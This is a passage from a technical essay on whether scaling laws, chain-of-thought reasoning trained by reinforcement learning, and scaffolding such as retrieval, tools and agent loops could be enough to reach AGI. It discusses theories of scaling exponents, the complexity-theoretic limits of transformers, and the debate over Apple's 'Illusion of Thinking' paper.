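Todd's argument is about AI progress as a whole. It assumes that individual scaling curves flatten, so it would still hold if any particular scaling law failed. The record supporting it is short, with only a handful of changes in what drives progress since 2020. The argument also depends on growth in compute and in the research workforce, which Todd expects to slow around 2030.

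### How far a straight line reaches

All these versions except Sutton's argue by induction that a trend which has held over many orders of magnitude will probably hold over the next few. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how strong this evidence is. If someone starts with no idea how likely the trend is to survive a tenfold increase, and then sees it survive n increases in a row, the chance that it survives the next m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Kaplan and colleagues covered eight orders of magnitude of compute. Eight successes give an 82% chance of two more, 69% of four more and 47% of ten more. Confidence should fall as the trend is extrapolated further, as the rule implies, but the rule also treats each tenfold step as an independent trial, which is unrealistic when every step draws on the same supply of text.

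How far away AGI is on the curve matters, but nobody knows what loss an AGI would have. The closest benchmark is how well people predict text. Branwen estimates that models are more than 0.4 bits per character worse than people. In the formula he uses for GPT-3, loss falls as C^(−0.048), where C is compute. If a model with GPT-3's compute scores 1.1 bits per character, matching a human score of h bits would take (1.1/h)^(1/0.048) times as much compute. Branwen quotes a 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who used people's guesses to conclude that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

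| Assumed human score (bits per character) | Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | already reached |
| 1.0 | 7 times |
| 0.7 | 12,000 times |
| 0.6 | 300,000 times |

80,000 Hours expects a training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to be possible by around 2028, which is more than 60,000 times GPT-3's compute. That is enough to reach a human score of 0.7 but not 0.6. If the exponent is 0.040 instead of 0.048, even 0.7 takes about 80,000 times GPT-3's compute, more than that run would provide. The calculation also ignores the irreducible loss, and a system that predicts text as well as people might still fall short of AGI, or might have reached it earlier. The curve therefore can't be used to estimate the compute needed for AGI to within several orders of magnitude.

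Branwen extrapolated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower its loss from 1.73 to 1.24, or by almost 30%. He compared this with a halving of the loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but the halving seems to come from mixed units. He calculated GPT-2's loss with base-2 logarithms, while OpenAI's formula uses natural ones. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, and the drop to GPT-3 is about a quarter. The correction helps his case, because the projected drop is then slightly larger than the earlier one that had impressed him.

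But his extrapolation ends at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 300 times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to have broken down.

The name "law" suggests more certainty than the evidence supports. Todd himself says in a footnote that the scaling laws are only regularities in the data. Researchers have revised both the exponents and the formula since 2020, but the general shape has survived, with loss falling smoothly and ever more slowly. GPT-3 landed on a curve that OpenAI had fitted to much smaller models, which is better evidence than a fit made afterwards because the prediction could easily have failed. The record supports expecting the next tenfold or hundredfold increase in scale to lower the loss. It gives much less reason to trust the exact figure predicted, and very little reason to extend the curve to an unknown scale.

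### Cutting a surface into smaller pieces

A good theory could do better than induction, because it would let us predict when the power law should stop. The oldest of the main candidates is in Sharma and Kaplan's *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). A network represents each input as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that the points lie on a surface, or manifold, with a much smaller number of dimensions, d, as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

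A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N cells. If each cell has sides of length s, then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d). Inside a cell, the network approximates the true function with a flat piece, and the error from ignoring the curvature grows as s². The loss above its floor grows as the square of that error, or s⁴. Substituting for s gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

which is a power law with exponent 4/d. The more dimensions the surface has, the more slowly the loss falls.

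To test this, Sharma and Kaplan generated artificial data with random "teacher" networks that had between 2 and 19 input features, and trained "student" networks to imitate them. The exponents matched 4/d closely. Language fitted less well, since the 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in GPT-type models. The measurement doesn't contradict the theory, which strictly predicts only that the exponent should be at least 4/d. Later work has widened the gap between the implied and measured dimensions. The theory describes the loss above its floor, and the 2022 formula, which separates out the floor, has a parameter exponent of 0.34, which implies about 12 dimensions.

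The theory appeals to proponents because it explains why the straight line is so long. With 53 dimensions, halving the side of every cell takes 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, times as many parameters. The six orders of magnitude in the 2020 experiments would have shortened the sides by only 23%, and three more would shorten them by another 12%. Such a small change should have no dramatic effect. With 12 dimensions, though, the same six orders would cut the sides to about a third of their length, which makes this argument much weaker.

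Sharma and Kaplan call their theory conjectural and list ways the power law could end. A model may run out of data and start to overfit. Randomness in the data sets a minimum for the loss. The surface might also be shaped like a pancake, with a thickness that only very large models can resolve. Those models would have to divide up extra dimensions, so their loss would fall more slowly. The theory also assumes that the right prediction varies smoothly across the surface, which is a strong assumption for text, where a single "not" can change what comes next.

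### What happens when only one ingredient grows

Sharma and Kaplan then worked with three researchers at Google to extend the account to data. Their paper, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes two kinds of scaling. If a developer keeps the model fixed and adds data, the loss approaches the best that model can do, and the gap shrinks as 1/D, where D is the amount of data. The paper calls this variance-limited scaling, because the gap comes from chance differences between training sets. The exponent is 1 whatever kind of data is used. If the model is instead so large that data is the bottleneck, more data lets it resolve finer detail on the surface. In this resolution-limited case, the exponent is usually below 1 and depends on d.

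So the plateau that the 2022 formula predicts when only one ingredient grows is not evidence against the scaling laws. A later theoretical paper, *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), adds that the two behaviours occur together rather than in separate regimes. In the simple models it analyses, one bottleneck always has a resolution-limited exponent, while everything else follows the variance-limited pattern.

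Bahri and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss in the resolution-limited case. If the true function, the model and the loss are all smooth enough, and the model fits every training point, the loss is at most a constant times D^(−1/d). This supports the proponents' case because it rules out an early plateau, but the limit is weak. With 53 dimensions, ten times the data lowers it by only 4%. The proof also assumes noise-free data, and text is noisy. They say they have not rigorously proved their variance-limited result for training in finite batches, which is how developers train language models.

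They also found in experiments that merging the categories in an image-recognition task left the exponents unchanged, but switching to different images or adding noise changed them substantially.

### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given one or hasn't. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.

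They also assume that the skills follow a version of Zipf's law, the observation that the frequency of a word falls as a power of its rank. If k is a skill's rank, the share of tokens that need it is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ

where α is a positive constant and ζ is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all ranks, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each token needs exactly one skill. The average loss on a token is b if the model lacks the skill and a lower value, a, if the model has it. A model that has learned the first n skills then has the loss

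L_n = a × (share of tokens needing skills 1 to n) + b × (share needing the rest)

Since the two shares add up to 1, this is the same as

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The loss above the floor is proportional to the tail of the sum, that is, to how often the unlearned skills come up. For large n, an integral approximates the tail well. The integral of x^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

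L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (αζ) × n^(−α)

The sum of a power law's tail also follows a power law, with an exponent smaller by one. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α). With α = 0.083, learning ten times as many skills lowers that loss by about 17%.

The same reasoning gives a law for data. Suppose a model must see a skill τ times to learn it. In D training examples, skill n comes up about D × p_n times, so the last skill learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. That n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the parameter exponent, which can be checked against published fits.

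| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent the model predicts | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

The prediction is close for the 2022 fit. In the other two fits, one of which corrects the 2022 fit, the data exponent is the larger one.

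Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. The network learned each subtask abruptly, starting with the common ones, but its average loss followed a smooth power law. So a network can gain individual skills suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly.

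The evidence from real language models is weaker. The researchers measured the loss of seven models from the Pythia family on about 10 million tokens. The first six gave an exponent of 0.083. The researchers left out the seventh and largest because it did not fit, although it is the most important point for judging whether the curve continues. They then sorted 10,000 tokens into clusters according to which parameters the smallest model seemed to use, and treated each cluster as a skill. Cluster size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The exponent of 0.083 predicts a slope of −1.08, but an exponent of 0.34 would predict −1.34, which is also within the margin, so the test can't distinguish between two very different scaling laws.

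On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so if the theory is right, most tokens must depend on many skills. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest". Their theory also treats skills as independent, although a language model can hardly learn algebra before arithmetic.

If the quantization model is right, the power law will hold until there are no more skills to learn, provided that rare skills are no harder to learn than common ones. The quantization model doesn't predict when that point will come. It also implies that scaling on a body of text will never teach a skill that doesn't help predict that text, so the loss could follow the power law exactly while a language model still lacked something that AGI needs.

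Zipf-like frequencies also occur outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found them in the board positions that a game-playing program encounters in Connect Four and Pentago. The paper also notes that no complete model explains scaling laws in RL, which matters for Amodei's broader hypothesis. Scaling laws may not even require a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of points and found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. This counts against frequency as the whole explanation, but it supports the proponents' case because it suggests that scaling doesn't depend on one special property of text.

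### Overlapping features

Another explanation is based on how a network stores information. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is called the network's width. There are far more features worth recording, such as topic, tone and grammatical role, than numbers in the list. The network can fit them in by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible lists and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

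*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies this in a small model where experimenters can make superposition weak or strong. With weak superposition, the model represents only the most common features. The loss is the total frequency of the features it leaves out, much as in the quantization model, and depends heavily on the data. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the model's width halves the interference. In the experiments, the exponent for width stayed near 1 across a wide range of data and rose only when feature frequencies fell off steeply.

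Liu and Gore (2026) make the boldest theoretical claim for regularity in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that generic mechanisms fix all the exponents, so that loss falls as one over width because of superposition, as one over depth because the layers average out each other's errors, and as one over the cube root of training time. On this view, all current language models belong to one "universality class", and changes to the data or the architecture affect only the coefficients.

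A rough calculation supports them. A transformer's parameter count, N, grows as its depth times the square of its width. If depth and width grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss that falls as one over width falls as N^(−1/3). That exponent, about 0.33, is close to the parameter exponents of 0.34 and 0.348 in the two fits that include a floor on the loss.

Other theorists disagree about the role of data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text. They derive the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. Their formula has no adjustable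 constants, and it closely matched the scaling of models they trained on two small datasets, TinyStories and WikiText. If the exponent depends on such statistics, a different kind of text can change it. The superposition account also implies a limit, because a network wide enough to give every feature its own direction would have no interference left to reduce. Nobody knows how many features language has.

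### Breaks that earlier data can't reveal

Many measured scaling curves are not single straight lines. Some start flat, at the level of random guessing, and turn into a power law only later. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such cases in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It joins several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend, it reads

L(x) = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

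Here x is the quantity that grows, such as compute, and a is the floor. The curve bends at d₁, and f₁ sets how gradual the bend is. The slope is c₀ before the bend and c₀ + c₁ after it.

When x is well below d₁, the last factor is almost exactly 1, whatever the slope will be later. If a curve with no floor and a slope of 0.05, like the compute law of 2020, goes completely flat after the bend (c₁ = −0.05, with f₁ = 0.5), the loss at a tenth of the bend's compute is only 0.025% above the straight line. The loss is 1.7% above the line at the bend and 12% above it at ten times that compute. The best available formulas are off by whole percentage points, so no one could detect a deviation of 0.025%, and a law can still appear to hold perfectly one order of magnitude before it ends.

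Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates quite accurately and that curves usually need few breaks. They acknowledge that with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit after the fact proves little. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes that extrapolations from a single best-fitting curve are inherently uncertain, even with a formula this flexible. The smoothness of the pretraining curve so far is therefore weaker evidence that the law will hold than it appears to be. None of this is evidence that the law is about to break, and a break can also make a curve steeper.

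### No known failure point

Proponents are right that no one has derived a scale at which the pretraining law must fail, apart from the irreducible loss. The stronger claim that the law has no other failure point would need a proof about real transformers trained on real text. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest attempt. It treats a network as a long chain of blocks and proves conditions under which ever larger networks approach a definite limit. Roughly, the later blocks must not magnify differences between their inputs and must settle quickly to a common form. Under such conditions, the paper derives upper bounds on the loss that fall as power laws in model size and data. It finds that GPT-2-like designs meet the conditions but GPT-1-like designs do not.

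Even this result would not fully support the proponents' case, because in the theory a scaling law is the rate at which a model approaches its limit, and that limit may be good or poor. Shu and colleagues also find that the error from limited training shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, whereas Liu and Gore derive a power law. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations for resolution-limited scaling alone. None of the theories predicts an early end to scaling, but this is only modest support for the view that the laws will hold, because the theories disagree about what sets the exponents.

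The pretraining law only has to hold over the range that developers will pay for. 80,000 Hours estimates that the largest training run possible by 2028 is about 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It is reasonable to expect the loss to keep falling over that range, given the law's record so far and the lack of any theory that rules it out. However, the loss curve doesn't show whether AGI can be reached within that range.

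## How chain of thought extends a fixed network

A lower loss means better predictions, but it doesn't change how much computation a transformer can do before it outputs the next token. Each token goes through the same layers once, whether the model is naming the capital of France or giving the result of a thousand-step calculation. Chain of thought avoids this limit without changing the network, which is why most versions of the sufficiency claim depend on it.

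### A fixed number of layers

In one pass through a 100-layer transformer, the first layer processes all the prompt's tokens at once, each later layer works on the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the next token. The longest chain of operations that each depend on the previous one is therefore about 100 layers long. A longer prompt increases the work in each layer but doesn't add layers. If a problem needs 1,000 dependent steps, a single pass may be too short, unless some shortcut does many of the steps at once.

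When a model writes out its steps, the software appends each new token to the text, and the network processes it together with everything before it. A token chosen from the last layer's output thus becomes input to the first layer. After 1,000 tokens, the longest series of dependent operations in a 100-layer network can be about 100,000 layers long, with no added parameters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares the written tokens to the recurrent state that a transformer lacks. Only the token returns to the first layer, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so the model has to spread a large intermediate result over many tokens.

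Larger models usually have more layers, so scaling also adds depth. But doubling the number of layers only doubles the depth of a pass, while a chain of thought can multiply the total depth of computation by thousands.

### Five objects and eight swaps

Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE and someone swaps pairs of them eight times. A model that writes out its steps only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest order.

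| Swap | Positions exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | BECDA |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | BEDCA |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | AEDCB |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | ADECB |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | CDEAB |
| 7 | 3 and 5 | CDBAE |
| 8 | 2 and 4 | CABDE |

Each line takes the same small amount of work, however long the series is. If the network applied the swaps one at a time in a single pass, it would need at least one layer per swap. It can use fewer layers by working on several parts of the series at once. For example, it can work out that swaps 1 and 2 together turn ABCDE into BECDA while also working out the combined effect of swaps 3 and 4. It can then combine the results from neighbouring parts.

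| Round | Effect of each block of swaps on ABCDE |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: BECDA. Swaps 3–4: EBDCA. Swaps 5–6: DCBAE. Swaps 7–8: ADEBC |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: AEDCB. Swaps 5–8: DAECB |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: CABDE |

You join two blocks by reading the later one as an instruction for reordering the earlier one. DAECB means "take the fourth object, then the first, fifth, third and second", so applying it to AEDCB gives CABDE.

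Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list of swaps will still need more layers than a fixed network has, unless some method needs only a fixed number of rounds, and nobody has found one. As *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) notes, Barrington showed in 1989 that combining a string of rearrangements of five objects is "complete" for a large class of problems called NC¹, which means that a fixed-depth method for this problem would give one for every problem in the class. Limiting the rearrangements to swaps doesn't make the problem easier, because any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps.

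A network with 100 layers that uses several layers per round could in principle handle millions of swaps in one pass. The practical obstacle for this problem is that the network may not learn the pairing method during training. The depth limit is more serious for problems with no known shortcut of this kind, because the depth they need may grow almost as fast as the number of steps.

### What the theorems prove

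Theorists measure the power of a transformer by comparing it with circuits, which are fixed networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output. Three classes of problems matter most here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a depth that stays the same however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
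- NC¹ allows the depth to grow as the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has only two inputs. It contains everything in TC⁰.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. It contains everything in NC¹.

A single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof, which replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. Attention averages over the whole text, and majority gates can compute these averages without extra depth as the text grows. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit.

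Written steps increase this power by an amount that depends on how the chain's length grows with the input length, n.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, such as the swap problem, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
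| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can solve |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the results for linear and polynomial chains. They also cite Feng and colleagues, who had shown that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a particular modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports Li and colleagues' finding that, at fixed numerical precision, written steps let a transformer with few layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

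The result for very short chains follows from how few of them are possible. If the input has n tokens and each token in the chain is one of two symbols, there are only n possible chains of log₂ n tokens. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses this idea to prove that a fixed-depth circuit can check every possible chain at once and accept if any of them leads to a yes. The argument fails for chains of n tokens, because there are 2ⁿ of them. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about ten, so a brief remark before the answer adds little.

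For polynomial chains, the proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up all the moves so far to find the position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol written then. Any program that finishes in t steps on the machine can therefore be imitated with a chain of about t tokens.

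These constructions idealise the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let the numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length. They also assume that attention is spread evenly over the selected tokens and ignores the rest, and they slightly change how the network normalises its numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also imitate any Turing machine if the chain is unlimited. But real models have a maximum text length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

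### The conjectures in late 2026

The theorems place a single pass inside TC⁰, but nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, or even than NC¹. The claim that a single pass can't solve the swap problem at every length therefore rests on a conjecture. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. A proof that they differ seems far off. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) calls proving strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth two a major open problem.

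Two breakthroughs in the autumn of 2026 left the question open. In October, OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time, which is faster than exponential but still far slower than polynomial. The refutation does not affect the conjectures Merrill and Sabharwal rely on, which are that classes such as NC¹ and P are larger than TC⁰.

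A month later, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

The conjectures therefore still stand, though the fall of the exponential-time hypothesis shows that wide acceptance is not proof. Part of the limit is proven for models with constant numerical precision. A single pass through such a model can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates, and theorists have proved that AC⁰ circuits can't compute a majority vote over inputs of every length.

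The conjectures matter less to the sufficiency claim than they might seem to, because long chains can solve everything in P whether or not the conjectures are true. If TC⁰ turned out to equal P, single passes would be more powerful than theorists believe, which would help the case for current architectures.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Researchers first got models to write out their steps by prompting. Nye and colleagues called these steps a "scratchpad" in 2021, and Wei and colleagues introduced the term "chain of thought" in 2022. In Wei and colleagues' method, the prompt contains a few worked solutions, and the model continues in the same style. Prompting draws on whatever reasoning the model picked up in pretraining and doesn't teach it to reason better.

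OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build o1 from GPT-4o in 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with R1. 80,000 Hours reports that o1 scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023.

In the training loop, the model writes several chains of thought, say eight, for one problem. They differ because the model chooses tokens partly at random. A checking program then scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of the eight are right, the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each chain is weighted by its score minus the average, so the two successful chains get +0.75 each and the six failures get −0.25 each. Training makes the tokens in the successful chains more likely and those in the failures less likely, and the adjusted model moves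 on to the next problem. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Errors compound over a chain of thought, which helps to explain why reinforcement learning on these chains took off only once base models were good enough. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, only about 0.5% of its chains are free of errors. At 99%, about 60% are. 80,000 Hours writes that the method did not seem to work before 2023, because unreliable steps ruined the chains and left nothing to reinforce. Here, better pretraining and longer reasoning depend on each other.

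A model can learn to reason without being shown how. According to 80,000 Hours, R1 learned to reflect on its answers, backtrack after mistakes and consider several hypotheses from a simple version of the loop. Developers can also train the next model on successful chains. The program checks only the final answer, which a chain can reach through faulty reasoning or a lucky guess, so 80,000 Hours goes too far in describing such data as known to be correct.

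### What a network can express and what it learns

The theorems give only weak support to the sufficiency claim, even if their premises are true. If human thinking is a kind of computation, and a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any computation, then a transformer with the right parameters could think as well as a person. But very simple machines can also carry out any computation if they have enough memory and time, and nobody takes this as evidence that they are close to AGI.

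Merrill and Sabharwal construct suitable parameters by hand, which shows that they exist but not that training on text or by RL would find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate such results to how trained models behave. Merrill and Sabharwal mention early evidence of a gap between the two, including a 2023 finding that GPT-4 did worse as the number of dependent steps in a problem grew.

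Another gap is the amount of computation required. An algorithm that takes n³ steps would need a trillion tokens for an input of 10,000 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be intractable in practice. Much of the work that AGI would have to do, such as choosing a research question, also has no known procedure to imitate. The model would have to find useful steps by itself, but the training loop works best where a program can check the result.

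The theorems answer the objection that the fixed depth of transformers rules out long reasoning in principle. They provide almost no evidence about whether training will make models good at long reasoning, which only experiments can show.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known experiment that seemed to show a ceiling came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues compared models that RL had trained to write long chains of thought with similar models that answered more directly. One pair was DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the other was a single model run with and without thinking. The team tested them on puzzles it could enlarge without changing the rules, by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers to carry across a river.

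On small puzzles, the direct models matched or beat the thinking models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The Apple researchers concluded that thinking models delay the collapse but have the same fundamental limitations as the direct models.

The theory of written steps would predict a delay, but the collapse is harder to interpret. In the disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Suppose a model knows the method, makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never fixes an error. It would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks (127 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and less than 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves).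 Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model is equally reliable on each move at every puzzle size. The collapse would still reveal a weakness in reliability, which training might reduce.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to the way the researchers scored the answers. Its human author credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main criticisms:

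- Some solutions were too long for the models to write out, and the models showed some awareness of this limit. At ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution takes about 330,000 tokens.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution, so the scoring program marked every model as failing them.
- The length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The disk puzzle needs many moves, but each follows from a simple rule.

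The reply recommends that researchers accept other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves, so that they can distinguish whether a model understands a method from whether it can carry it out.

Including unsolvable puzzles was a plain error, and results on them should not count. The objection about output length matters only for the largest puzzles, and it doesn't show that the models would have succeeded with longer outputs. The experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in writing, but weak evidence for a fundamental limit on reasoning, because small errors that add up could produce the same results.

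The most informative later evidence comes from other tasks that need many dependent steps. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark in September 2026. Genewein and colleagues list the AI refutations of the exponential-time hypothesis among the year's achievements, along with the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. OpenAI's refutation came with a version for the proof checker Lean, which rejects a proof if even one step is faulty. The collapse that Apple measured was not a general limit on how long models can sustain a line of reasoning. But in these tasks, unlike in the puzzles, a model can run a checker, find its mistake and try again, so it can succeed without being able to write thousands of moves in a row without an error.

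## What retrieval, tools and agent loops add

A language model can't run a proof checker by itself. Other software has to read what the model writes, run the checker and add the result to the model's input. This software is part of the scaffolding, which changes what the model reads, what happens to its output and how often it runs, but not the network's parameters. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bare model only turns one string of text into another, which suits few long tasks. Such a model struggles when a task has several parts, involves trial and error or depends on stored memories.

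### Retrieval

A model stores the facts it learns in its parameters. It learns rare facts poorly because few training passages mention them, and it has no information about events after its training ended. Retrieval addresses both problems by keeping text in a database outside the model. Software represents each stored passage as a list of numbers, with similar passages getting similar lists. It converts the text the model is working on in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model. Developers can then update the system's knowledge by changing the stored text.

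RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues presented in 2021, was an early test of how many parameters a database can replace. As Davidson and colleagues recount, the team added retrieval to pretrained models. The extra training took less than 3.3% of the original compute, and the cost of running the models rose by less than 10%. On a large collection of web text, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval made better predictions than a model without retrieval that had 1.5 billion parameters, roughly 9 times as many. A 425-million-parameter model with retrieval beat a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it, which was roughly 18 times as large.

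How much retrieval helped depended heavily on the text. On two other datasets, it made almost no difference. On Wikipedia articles, even the smallest model with retrieval beat the largest without it, which had about 43 times as many parameters. Part of that gain may have come from stored passages that closely resembled the test articles.

If the quantization model described earlier is right, retrieval is useful because language models learn rare pieces of knowledge most slowly as they scale, and a database can supply many of these with little extra compute. But retrieval can't give a model the skill to use them. A model given the right legal precedent still has to work out whether it applies.

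### Tools and programs

Language models make mistakes in long calculations because they predict each digit, so developers let them use a calculator. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as the tool's name followed by the calculation. The software then pauses the model, runs the tool, adds the answer to the text and lets the model continue.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. This took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. It then outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. It did not improve significantly at translation even though it had a translator, so access to a tool does not guarantee better performance.

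GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, but that ratio overstates the benefit of the tools because GPT-3 was far too large for the amount of text it trained on. According to the 2022 scaling formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have matched GPT-3's loss with roughly 40% of the compute, which would reduce the ratio to about 8.

A code interpreter is a more general tool than a calculator, because the model can write a new program for each problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a model that writes out every move can make a mistake on any of them. If it writes a short program instead, it only has to get the method right once, and the interpreter carries it out exactly.

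Parsel, a system from 2023, applies the same idea to harder programming problems. A model first describes the functions it needs in plain language, along with tests they must pass. A second model writes several versions of each function, and the software searches for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems in the APPS benchmark, while AlphaCode and Codex, two earlier systems that wrote whole programs, solved no more than 14.5%.

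### The agent loop

An agent uses tools repeatedly and decides what to do next from the results. Asked to repair a program, for example, it might go through these steps:

1. It plans to reproduce the fault before changing anything.
2. It asks the software to run the program's tests.
3. The software runs them and returns an error message that names a file.
4. The agent revises its plan, opens the file, edits it and runs the tests again.

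The pattern of alternating written reasoning with actions is known as ReAct. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as

a_t = π(h_t), o_t = E(a_t), h_(t+1) = h_t followed by (a_t, o_t)

Here h_t is the history of the task up to step t, π is the model's choice of action a_t, and E is the environment, which returns the observation o_t. The software adds each action and its result to the history, which the model rereads before each action. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the agent can use information from earlier steps only if it is still in the text the model reads.

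The history eventually becomes too long. At 2,000 tokens per step, an agent fills a context of 256,000 tokens after 128 steps. The simplest remedy is to cut off part of the history, which may remove something the agent needs later. Better scaffolds save information outside the context and bring back what is relevant. Davidson and colleagues describe several early designs:

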